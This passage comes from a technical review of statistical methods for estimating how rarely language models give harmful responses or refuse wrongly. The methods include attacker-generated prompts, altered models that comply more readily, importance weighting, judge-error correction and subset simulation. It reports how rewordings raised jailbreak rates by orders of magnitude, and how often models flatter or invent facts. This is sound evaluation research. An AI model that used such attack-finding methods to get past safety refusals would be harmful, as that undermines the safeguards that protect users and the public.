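μ = (v − φ)/(t − φ).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. If t and φ are known exactly, an unbiased estimate of v gives an unbiased estimate of μ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error rates from responses that people have also labelled. Harmful responses can be more common in that calibration set than in the test, but the judge must have the same t and φ in both.

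The subtraction is very sensitive to errors in φ when failures are rare. In the example, v is 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ and φ is 10⁻⁴. The corrected rate is 52 per cent too high if the tester underestimates φ by 20 per cent, and it is negative if the tester overestimates φ by 40 per cent.

Suppose the tester estimates φ from m harmless responses with human labels. Its variance is about φ/m, and dividing by t − φ ≈ t carries the error over to μ. Keeping this source of relative standard error down to r therefore requires

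m ≈ φ/(t²μ²r²),

which is 6.7 million labels for a 10 per cent error. People could estimate μ equally well by labelling 2.3 million ordinary responses and ignoring the judge. Comparing the two formulas shows that inversion needs fewer human labels than counting only if φ is below about t²μ, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ here.

Using error rates measured on another model's responses avoids the labelling but can introduce a large bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the bias grows in proportion to 1/(t − φ). On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge had a t − φ of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Sharing error rates between models on these questions led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. When failures are rare, the bias can be large even with a good judge. If two models both have the example's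 failure rate, but φ is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ on the second model's responses, using the first model's φ makes the second model's estimated failure rate 2.3 times its true rate.

Inversion also fails when a judge reports no positives. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that such a judge may never flag anything, so without independent human data, a judged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

### Rechecking a random subset

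A more robust correction has people recheck some verdicts, chosen at random with known probabilities. For attempt i, let Vᵢ be the judge's verdict and Yᵢ the label that a human reviewer would give, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The tester sets a recheck probability πᵢ > 0, which may depend on the prompt, the response and the verdict. Let Rᵢ = 1 if the recheck takes place and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

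μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(Xᵢ) [Vᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Vᵢ)].

Because Rᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the ratio Rᵢ/πᵢ averages 1. The bracket therefore averages Vᵢ + Yᵢ − Vᵢ = Yᵢ, and the earlier proof applies with human labels in place of verdicts. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives this estimator without importance weights. The estimator is valid however bad the judge is, as long as the recheck probabilities are known and stay above some positive minimum, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes of a closely related method.

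For independent attempts the variance is

(1/n) {Var(wY) + E[w² (Y − V)² (1/π − 1)]}.

Only wrong verdicts contribute to the second term. If a verdict has probability e of being wrong, the best use of a fixed number of rechecks is to make π proportional to w√e, capped at 1. Zrnic and Candès likewise recommend concentrating labels where they expect the largest errors, but with importance weights, a verdict's weight matters as well as its chance of being wrong.

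| Class and verdict | Weight | Chance that the verdict is wrong | Recheck rate, relative to B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 19.6 | 100% | 25,000 |
| B, harmful | 0.0796 | 10% | 32 |
| B, harmless | 0.0796 | 0.01% | 1 |
| C, harmless | 0.00015 | 2.4% | 0.03 |
| D, harmless | 0.0001 | 9% | 0.04 |
| C, harmful | 0.00015 | 0.04% | 0.004 |
| D, harmful | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.001 |

The tester should recheck every positive verdict with a large weight, which is easy because there are so few. The tester should also recheck many more negative verdicts in class B than in class D, even though those in class D are far more doubtful. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues similarly send the positives with the most influence on the estimate to experts.

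Suppose people recheck all of the judge's positive verdicts in A and B, half of the negative ones in B, and 1 per cent of everything else. Getting the error down to 10 per cent then takes about 97,000 attempts and 13,000 human labels. Without the judge, 86,000 attempts would be enough, but people would have to label all of them.

Rechecking only positive verdicts is simpler and removes every false positive, but the estimate still omits the failures the judge missed, so it is 10 per cent too low in the example. To remove that bias, the tester has to give negative verdicts some chance of a recheck. If that chance is very small, the estimate will again depend on rare results with very large weights.

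The tester can change the recheck probabilities as labels come in, as long as they set each one before seeing the corresponding label. Stopping when the error bar looks small enough is riskier, because ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that allow for this kind of stopping.

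### What counts as a failure?

Rechecking makes the estimate unbiased relative to the human label, but that label can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the formula for judge errors to human reviewers, so a human false positive rate of 10⁻⁴ would bias the estimate as much as the same rate in the judge. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people generally missed more positive cases when such cases were rarer. Someone rechecking class B's negative verdicts would see one failure in about 10,000 responses and might well overlook it.

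Other disagreements are about what counts as harmful. Some responses comply with a harmful request but would be useless to anyone who acted on them. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because they were rating the willingness to comply. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, the judge instead scores how specific and convincing an answer is. Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful if a StrongREJECT judge scores it at 0.75 or more, so their rates near 10⁻⁴ measure how often responses reach that score.

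The difference can be large when a test samples many responses. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 answer each of 50 plain requests 100 times. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, but only half got one that passed a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers estimated the success rate at about 42 per cent from an informal reading. Useless compliance is a failure when testing whether a model refuses, but mostly isn't when estimating the harm that the model enables.

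Written rules leave borderline cases too. Some models in Bin Safi's study answered a request for help with stealing card data by explaining how to protect it. Classifying such replies as evasion instead of refusal raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points but barely changed the share of compliant replies. Two human raters agreed on 85 per cent of the responses from one model and 79 per cent from the other. When the reference judge labelled a response "evasive", people agreed with that label less than half the time.

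If reviewers disagree, the tester has to say whose label defines Y. It could be the verdict of one randomly chosen reviewer or the majority verdict of three. Suppose one ordinary response in 1,000 is borderline enough that 5 per cent of reviewers would call it harmful. These responses add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to μ under the random-reviewer rule, more than the whole failure rate in the example, but only about 7 × 10⁻⁶ under the majority rule. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) preserves the disagreement by estimating a separate rate for each demographic group of raters. It uses known recheck probabilities and sends more items to the groups whose labels the language model predicts worst.

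## What have experiments found?

These experiments test importance sampling on language models in settings where the answer could be checked, so most involve events simpler than a jailbreak. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retest Wu and Hilton's methods and dispute how to score them.

| Study | Reweights | Event | Source of the reference rate | Rates checked |
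|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | A target token comes next | 4.3 billion random prompts | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts (retest) | The same | The same | The same |
| Kim and colleagues | Prompts | Wrong majority answer in arithmetic | 1 billion draws from stored answers | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.125 |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses | Harmful answer to a fixed request | 10,000 responses per request | 10⁻⁴ and above |
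| Yang and colleagues | Responses | Specified features of the output | Separate estimate for each event | Down to 10⁻⁹ |

### Rare tokens in small models

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chat model. They built eight populations of prompts, such as hexadecimal strings, random English words and fragments of Python code. Each prompt had 21 to 34 tokens, nearly all drawn independently from known frequencies. The model always chose its most likely next token, and they estimated the probability that this token was one particular target, so the experiments involved no refusals and needed no judge.

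For each model and prompt population, the researchers ran 2³² random prompts and picked up to 256 target tokens with output rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each method a budget of about 65,000 runs. A naive test of that size would miss an event of probability 10⁻⁵ about half the time, and one of probability 10⁻⁹ almost always.

They tried two proposals. The simpler one treats positions as independent and chooses token v at position i with probability

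Qᵢ(v) ∝ Pᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

Here sᵢ(v) is a linear approximation to how much token v at position i raises the model's score for the target, averaged over prompts from Q. The constant T sets how strongly the proposal favours tokens with high sᵢ(v). Since s and Q depend on each other, the method refines them in turn over 256 batches of 256 prompts. It weights each batch using the proposal that produced it, so the estimate is unbiased for the same reason as with an attacker that learns during the test.

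The other proposal scores whole prompts, with Q(x) ∝ P(x) exp(ℓ(x)/T), where ℓ(x) is the model's score for the target after prompt x. It can favour combinations of tokens, but nobody can sample from it directly. A random walk therefore changes one token at a time, using a gradient search adapted from the GCG attack. The weight contains an unknown constant, which the method estimates from the same prompts. The result is

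μ̂ = Σ exp(−ℓ(Xᵢ)/T) Yᵢ / Σ exp(−ℓ(Xᵢ)/T),

a self-normalised estimate, which is not exactly unbiased. The walk also needs time to approach Q, so the method discards the first third of its steps.

Wu and Hilton conclude that testers can turn any method for finding attacks into an estimator this way, as long as they can compute the ratios. They tuned T on 100 more common tokens, with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Someone testing refusals could likewise tune an attacker on more common failures, but would have to assume that rarer failures behave similarly.

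The rival approach runs ordinary prompts and extrapolates from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output). One version fits a Gaussian curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each of 65,536 activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent. The table gives the average loss over the eight populations; lower is better.

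| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss for one token is μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, while the constant guess's loss of 2.62 corresponds to one 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high. Importance sampling performed best at every size, but its estimates of the rate were still rough.

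The independent-token method got worse as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. The method's performance also varied widely between populations. On the four-layer model, its loss was 0.99 for English words but 2.31 for hexadecimal strings, barely better than the constant baseline's 2.48.

According to Yang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2026) have since made estimation in this setting computationally more efficient.

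### A dispute about scoring

The loss above is infinite when an estimate is zero, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate z with azᶜ + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that this adjustment requires the true rates, which a real tester doesn't have. The losses in the table are for the adjusted estimates, in which every zero became b.

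In Parulekar and Liu's plots of the unadjusted estimates, both importance-sampling methods frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens. An unbiased method can still give estimates that are too low in most tests, as it did in the four-class example.

They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

μ^(α−2) · ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from μ to μ̂.

The factor in front keeps the loss for a given relative error about the same at every rate, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite. The exponent α sets how large the loss is for an underestimate compared with an overestimate. At α = 1.5, ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the earlier loss, which is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one.

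The ranking of the methods depends on the choice of α. At α = 1.5, a new method from Parulekar and Liu, which samples activations instead of prompts, beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombined activations beat the new method because their errors are mostly overestimates. A tester worried about underestimating the rate might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate it.

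The penalty for estimating a rate of zero depends on the choice of ε. At α = 1.5, the published ε is 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which makes the penalty about 30 if the true rate is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵, compared with about 3 for a tenfold error. A smaller ε would raise the penalties for a zero estimate, but Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

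The reference rates are noisy. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, 2³² prompts produce only about four failures, which gives a relative standard error of 48 per cent. At 10⁻⁵ the standard error is about 0.5 per cent. This noise is too small to explain the differences between methods, whose errors varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. For the rarest tokens, however, part of a method's apparent error comes from noise in the reference rate.

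### Learning a proposal for arithmetic questions

Kim and colleagues studied whole answers rather than single tokens, testing majority votes on nine arithmetic templates. The reference distribution P was uniform over the possible ways to fill a template's blanks. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b (at its low reasoning setting) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Their proposal comes from the cross-entropy method. Within some convenient family, it looks for the distribution Q closest to P_fail, the distribution of failures under P, which is proportional to P(x)f(x). It measures closeness by

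D(P_fail‖Q) = Σ P_fail(x) log P_fail(x) − Σ P_fail(x) log Q(x).

Only the last sum depends on Q, so the best Q maximises Σ P(x)f(x) log Q(x). The tester can estimate that sum from prompts drawn with the current proposal, as (1/n) Σ w(Xᵢ)Yᵢ log Q(Xᵢ). D(P_fail‖Q) differs from D_fail, the divergence in the rule for sample size, only by a term that doesn't involve Q. The method therefore penalises a proposal for neglecting a common kind of failure, which training for success alone does not do.

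If Q fills each blank independently, log Q(x) is a sum with one term per blank, and each blank has a separate solution. The new probability of value v is the weighted share of failures that contain it:

Σ w(Xᵢ)Yᵢ over prompts containing v / Σ w(Xᵢ)Yᵢ over all prompts.

Without the weights, the update would reinforce whatever values the current proposal already favoured.

In one template, the question is how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The fraction of blue balls can take 31 values, so 2/7 appears in 3.2 per cent of prompts under uniform sampling, but it appeared in 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures. With the small steps described earlier, the probability of sampling 2/7 would rise to about 55 per cent after ten rounds if exactly 82 per cent of the failures in each round had that fraction.

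The method needs failures to start, but at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, a first round of 500 prompts has a 99.5 per cent chance of containing none, and even 100,000 prompts contain only one on average. Filling the blanks independently also wastes prompts. If a model failed only on the pairs (3, 8) and (5, 9), half the proposal's prompts would use (3, 9) or (5, 8), which never fail.

### How large were the savings?

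The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, with 16 answers per vote. Failures there were unusually concentrated. The model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43, a pair of numbers that appears in only one in 540 randomly filled prompts.

The 156-fold saving is far from typical. Kim and colleagues report savings for 17 combinations of model and template, with a defensive share of 10 per cent and the most answers per vote. The median is 4.6, the second largest is 17, and the smallest is 1.00, which means no saving. These savings are also for the best combination of training size and test size, which a tester would not know beforehand. If the training prompts couldn't be reused in the estimate, the savings would at most halve, so the largest would still be at least 78.

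Savings grew with the number of answers in each vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, they rose from 3.7 with four answers to 16.4 with 16, because voting removes random mistakes and leaves the prompts that the model consistently gets wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective with a single answer, which is the usual case for a refusal.

To check the estimates, they stored 16 to 40 answers per prompt and calculated a reference rate from a billion votes, each formed by drawing from these answers with replacement. This is a fair test of the estimator because the estimates used the same stored answers. The reference rate is less reliable as a measure of how often the model itself fails. If a model errs on a prompt once in 1,000 answers, 16 stored answers have a 98 per cent chance of containing no error, and the prompt is then counted as one that never fails.

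The experiments also tested 99 per cent confidence intervals on 100 independent sample sets for each setting. A saving counted only if at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference rate. Because of this condition, coverage near 99 per cent in the counted results doesn't show that the intervals were reliable at every setting. A hundred sets is also a small number for testing coverage, because intervals with a true coverage of 96 per cent would pass about 23 per cent of the time.

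The lowest nonzero failure rate measured was 0.017 per cent, higher than the 0.001 per cent meant by "five nines" in the paper's title. The estimates could still distinguish between models that are all more than 99.9 per cent accurate. On one template, with 16 answers per vote, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025 per cent of prompts, compared with the 0.061 per cent given earlier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Harmful responses to a fixed request

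For each of their 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer by reweighting responses from an altered model that is more likely to comply. They choose the altered model by applying the same cross-entropy criterion to responses instead of prompts.

Researchers report that, across five models, importance sampling was about as accurate as naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it estimated probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from as few as 500 responses. They also measured flattery and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

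The reference values limit what these comparisons can establish. If the probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 ordinary responses will contain only one on average. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference values are less reliable at low probabilities. They exclude requests whose reference value is zero, about 82 per cent of the list for Olmo-3-7B.

Leaving out requests that produced no harmful responses also makes the remaining reference estimates too high. Among requests whose true probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁵, about 10 per cent will produce at least one in 10,000 samples and stay in the comparison. Their reference estimates will be at least 10⁻⁴, ten times the true value, so a perfectly accurate weighted estimate would look at least ten times too low.

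### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues then used xAI's Grok-3 to reword the requests without trying to get around the refusal. It refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity and produced 25 versions of each of the other 309. Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The table gives their estimates for one request, about spreading xenophobia.

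| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect. However, when the researchers drew ordinary responses to the worst rewordings, harmful ones did appear sooner, and the counts matched the weighted estimates. The figures for the original wording are harder to trust, because 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to confirm a probability of 10⁻⁷ and an importance-sampling estimate is often too low. But even if Phi-4's true probability for the original wording were 3 × 10⁻⁴, the worst rewording would raise it more than 600-fold.

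A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore give a very different failure rate from one that averages over wordings. If Phi-4 failed only on the worst of the 25 wordings, its average failure rate over them would be 0.0076, thousands of times the estimate for the original wording.

The same variation makes an attacker useful for choosing prompts. In this example, naive sampling would need about 30 times as many attempts to reach the same relative precision as a proposal that always used the failing version. Real traffic contains far more than 25 wordings, so the possible reduction in attempts is larger, but the attacker is also more likely to miss some of the wordings that fail.

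Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst prompt that a deployed model would meet. If a share F(τ) of prompts have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Estimates of F from a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings gave reliable predictions for the remaining 70 per cent. But almost every request had rewordings in both groups, so the test shows only that the method can predict failures on new wordings of requests already in the sample, which is easier than predicting failures on new requests.

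### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues also alter the model to make a chosen event more common, then reweight its outputs. Unlike the previous method, theirs doesn't need examples of the event to start. They train the altered model on a substitute score that gives partial credit, and they limit how far it moves from the original when the effective sample size falls.

One study tested more than 300 events from three families on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. It estimated each event's reference probability independently of the method under test. It criticises Wu and Hilton's token experiments for basing reference probabilities on too few hits, and the harmful-response experiments of Angell and colleagues for relying on a model to judge the responses.

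In Token Presence, the best-verified family, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, counting the computation for both training and sampling. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, so for a typical event, 95 per cent of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference. If the true rate were 10⁻⁸, they would lie between about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is precise enough to distinguish 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵ but not from 10⁻⁷. Naive Monte Carlo with 128 samples would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

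The 20-fold, 156-fold and 800-fold reductions can't be used to rank the methods, because naive sampling needs more samples as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, naive sampling needs 10,000 samples on average to find one failure, and a 20-fold reduction lowers that to 500. At 10⁻⁸, an 800-fold reduction lowers it from 100 million to 125,000. The units also differ, since Angell and colleagues count samples, Kim and colleagues count inferences, and Yang and colleagues measure computation.

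### Weighting prompts and responses together

A tester can use an attacker to write the prompts and an altered model to answer them. Write M(y|x) for the probability that the model under test gives response y to prompt x, M′(y|x) for the same probability under the altered model, and h(x, y) = 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then f(x) = Σ M(y|x)h(x, y), and

μ = Σ Q(x) M′(y|x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · [M(y|x)/M′(y|x)] · h(x, y),

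summed over all prompts and responses. Each harmful response counts with the product of its prompt weight and its response weight. The estimate is unbiased if Q can produce every prompt that can fail under P, and M′ can produce every harmful response that M can give to those prompts.

In the four-class example, suppose the altered model complies with half the prompts in classes B, C and D, and every harmful response within a class has the same weight.

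| Class | Prompt weight | f under M | f under M′ | Response weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0796 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.00016 |
| C | 0.00015 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.00006 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Class B's prompt weight is about 800 times class D's, but the products differ by less than a factor of three. Reaching a 10 per cent error then takes about 160 attempts, compared with 86,000 with the attacker alone and 25,000 with the best choice of prompts alone.

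The best way to choose prompts also changes. If v(x) is the relative variance of the weighted result from a single response to prompt x, the best Q(x) is proportional to

P(x) f(x) √(1 + v(x)).

Without an altered model, 1 + v(x) equals 1/f(x), which gives the earlier rule P(x)√f(x). With a perfect altered model, v(x) is zero, so the rule becomes P(x)f(x) and every attempt gives exactly μ.

Real response weights also vary within a class. If prompt weights and response weights are unrelated among the harmful results, their values of 1 + c² multiply. If each value is 10 and half of all attempts succeed, a 10 per cent error would take about 2,000 attempts when only one set of weights varies, but about 20,000 when both do. Errors in the log-probabilities of the prompt and the response also add together.

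For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose multiplying the response weights from every turn, while a simulated user writes the prompts. Their formula has no prompt weights because the simulated user represents P. If an attacker writes the user's turns instead, each turn t needs both factors:

[P(xₜ|H)/Q(xₜ|H)] · [M(yₜ|H, xₜ)/M′(yₜ|H, xₜ)],

where H is the conversation so far. The full weight is the product over all turns. The user model has to assign sensible probabilities even after replies that the original model would hardly ever give, since the altered model will produce many of them.

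### From arithmetic and tokens to refusals

The arithmetic and token experiments show that importance sampling can measure a rare failure with fewer samples when P and Q are known exactly. They also show that a learned proposal can find failures that a person wouldn't have guessed, such as the trouble with 2/7. Neither result depends on whether the failure is a wrong sum or a harmful answer, so both should also apply to refusals when those probabilities are available.

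The size of the saving is much less likely to carry over to refusal failures. It depends on how concentrated the failures are, and failures are easier to find in a template where only a few blanks vary. The rewording results suggest that refusal failures are also concentrated on particular prompts, but the wording of those prompts varies across a whole sentence. A proposal distribution that adjusts each blank separately might not capture what the failing versions have in common.

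Harmful compliance is also harder to check than a numerical answer or the presence of a token. A program can check either of those with practically no false positives, but harmful compliance needs a judge, whose false positives can outnumber the real failures when these are rare. An experiment that measured failures as rare as the rarest tokens would need a far better judge, or human checks of the samples with the largest importance weights.

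None of these experiments samples natural-language prompts from a learned attacker and reweights them to match real user traffic. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution P with another generative model, which would allow more natural prompts than sampling tokens independently. Angell and colleagues call a model of ordinary users' prompts an extremely valuable extension but leave it to future work. They used small sets of leading questions partly because typical prompts produce flattery or made-up facts too rarely for their 10,000-response check to work.

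## Can the rate be estimated without the attacker's probabilities?

If the attacker is closed or reaches its prompts by hidden steps, the tester can't calculate Q(x) and therefore can't calculate the weights. Several methods estimate small failure rates without weights, but they still need a stated P. They have other requirements, such as a graded score for near-failures or an assumption about failures too rare to observe.

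### Splitting a small probability

Suppose a judge scores each response from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and a score S of at least 0.9 counts as a failure. Any response that reaches 0.9 has also passed 0.3 and 0.6, so the failure rate is a product of three larger probabilities:

μ = Pr(S ≥ 0.3) × Pr(S ≥ 0.6 | S ≥ 0.3) × Pr(S ≥ 0.9 | S ≥ 0.6).

| Level | Share of the previous level that reaches it | Share of all responses | Expected number out of 13,700 samples |
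|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 2% | 274 |
| 0.6 | 2% | 0.04% | 274 |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 0.001% | 342 |

With n samples per level, a level with probability p adds about (1 − p)/(np) to the relative variance of the product. Here the three terms sum to 137/n, so reducing the relative error to 10 per cent requires 13,700 samples per level, or about 41,000 in total, instead of ten million. Five levels with a probability of 10 per cent each would require 22,500 samples in total for the same error.

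These figures assume independent samples at every level, which are hard to get. In practice, the tester keeps the prompts that reached a level and makes small random changes to them. If a change and its reverse are equally likely, the tester accepts a move from x to x′ with probability min(1, P(x′)/P(x)), provided that the new response also reaches the level. This random walk preserves the distribution of prompts above the level and uses ratios of P but no attacker probabilities. However, successive prompts resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

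Splitting also needs responses that fail partially. If every refusal scores 0 and every jailbreak scores 0.9 or more, then a score of at least 0.3 is as rare as a jailbreak, and the first level takes as many samples as naive Monte Carlo. The walk can get stuck on one kind of prompt. If another kind is missing from the first sample and small changes don't lead to it, the estimate will be too low, just as when an attacker rarely writes class B prompts.

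### RareTrap

RareTrap, a system by Eshra and colleagues, uses a form of splitting called subset simulation. Its P turns a random Gaussian point into a prompt, using the token embeddings of a second "surrogate" model. RareTrap tests 1,000 such prompts and sets a threshold that the most severe tenth of the responses reach. Each of the 100 surviving prompts starts a random walk that adds nine more, and the new set of 1,000 determines the next threshold. The rounds stop when the next threshold would pass the target. The estimate is then 0.1 raised to the number of completed rounds, times the share of the last 1,000 responses that meet the target.

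The walk moves the Gaussian point, so the tester only has to send prompts and read responses. This allowed tests of two commercial models for runaway response length.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Length that counts as failure | Estimated probability | Prompts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | 6,000 tokens | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high) | 20,000 tokens | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
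| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 20,000 tokens | 1.31 × 10⁻² | 1,900 |

At a rate of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, naive Monte Carlo with 3,700 prompts would find about one failure. GPT-5.4's rate is 39 times Claude's at the same length, but the effort settings differ, and a safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the prompts sent to Claude. If the blocked prompts would otherwise have run long as often as the rest, the filter accounts for a factor of about 4 in the 39-fold difference.

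The rates depend heavily on P. Using a different surrogate model changed them by up to a factor of 100. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B generated more than 20,000 tokens on 55 per cent of prompts built from its own embeddings, but on 0.9 per cent of prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings.

Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five RareTrap runs with direct sampling in four settings, and each average fell within the 95 per cent interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. None of the results concerns refusals. RareTrap measures length and repetition, which increase gradually, whereas a model may go straight from refusing to complying.

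### Why thresholds chosen from the data matter

Splitting is exactly unbiased if the tester fixes the thresholds in advance, draws the first prompts from P, and copies survivors at random with equal chances. RareTrap instead sets each threshold from the scores just observed, which introduces a small bias.

Suppose the tester has n independent scores with no ties and sets the threshold at the k-th highest. The method takes the probability of reaching that threshold to be k/n. The true probability, U, varies from test to test, and the remaining rounds estimate μ/U. The average of 1/U is n/(k − 1), so the expected estimate is

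(k/n) · μ · n/(k − 1) = μ · k/(k − 1).

With 100 survivors, the estimate is about 1 per cent too high per round, or 3 per cent after three rounds. This bias is much smaller than the standard error, which would be about 17 per cent for the Claude estimate at high effort even with independent samples. With only ten survivors, the estimate would be 37 per cent too high after three rounds. Using (k − 1)/n instead of k/n would remove the bias in this simplified case, much as a tester who stops after a set number of successes can remove bias by leaving out the final success.

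RareTrap's samples aren't independent, because the prompts that set each threshold also start the next walks. Its estimate is therefore only approximately unbiased, and the bias shrinks with more samples.

Tied scores can cause a larger error. If 30 per cent of responses share the highest score, the threshold equals that score and all of them reach it, but the method still multiplies by 0.1. The estimate is then a third of what it should be. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that RareTrap doesn't correct for ties. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two rounds in a row, and they report no probability for that run.

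### Moving effort between partial responses

Splitting can also be applied to a response while the model is writing it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from protein simulation to do this. The model writes many responses to the same prompt in parallel. Every few tokens, the method groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to become harmful, then copies some and drops others so that the groups are about the same size.

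Suppose there are eight partial responses, each with a weight of 1/8, and only one looks promising. The method makes four copies of it, each with a weight of 1/32. It replaces the other seven with four random draws from among them, each with a weight of 7/32. The model then continues all eight. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses.

Resampling within groups is unbiased, however poor the grouping. If a partial response has weight wᵢ in a group with total weight W, and the group is resampled to n copies, the expected number of copies of that response is n·wᵢ/W. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the response's copies is wᵢ. This holds for whatever groups the method has just formed, so the tester can choose them from the data. Unlike RareTrap, the method never replaces an unknown probability with a preset 0.1.

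The grouping does affect the variance. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model on a toxic continuation of one opening, an event with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run used 14,336 samples.

| How the method groups partial responses | Average estimate | Samples that naive Monte Carlo would need, relative to this method |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score so far | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
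| By the model's activations, then by toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |

With random grouping, 91 per cent of runs gave an estimate of zero. Grouping by toxicity alone was less efficient than naive Monte Carlo, because a short opening is a poor guide to how the story will end. The best method in the table only halved the number of samples needed. Its average was within 4 per cent of the reference value, but that agreement is partly luck, because the reference comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million and so has a relative standard error of 28 per cent.

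Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B. The rarest event in their main results had a reference rate of 2.5 × 10⁻³, and the method's estimates averaged 3.1 × 10⁻³ over five runs.

The same responses can be reused to estimate the rate under a new definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the reference rate for another opening rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The versions that used activations gave estimates within about 2 per cent of the new rate. Two methods with proposals trained for the old definition underestimated it by about 60 per cent, because those proposals rarely produced the responses that counted as failures only under the new one.

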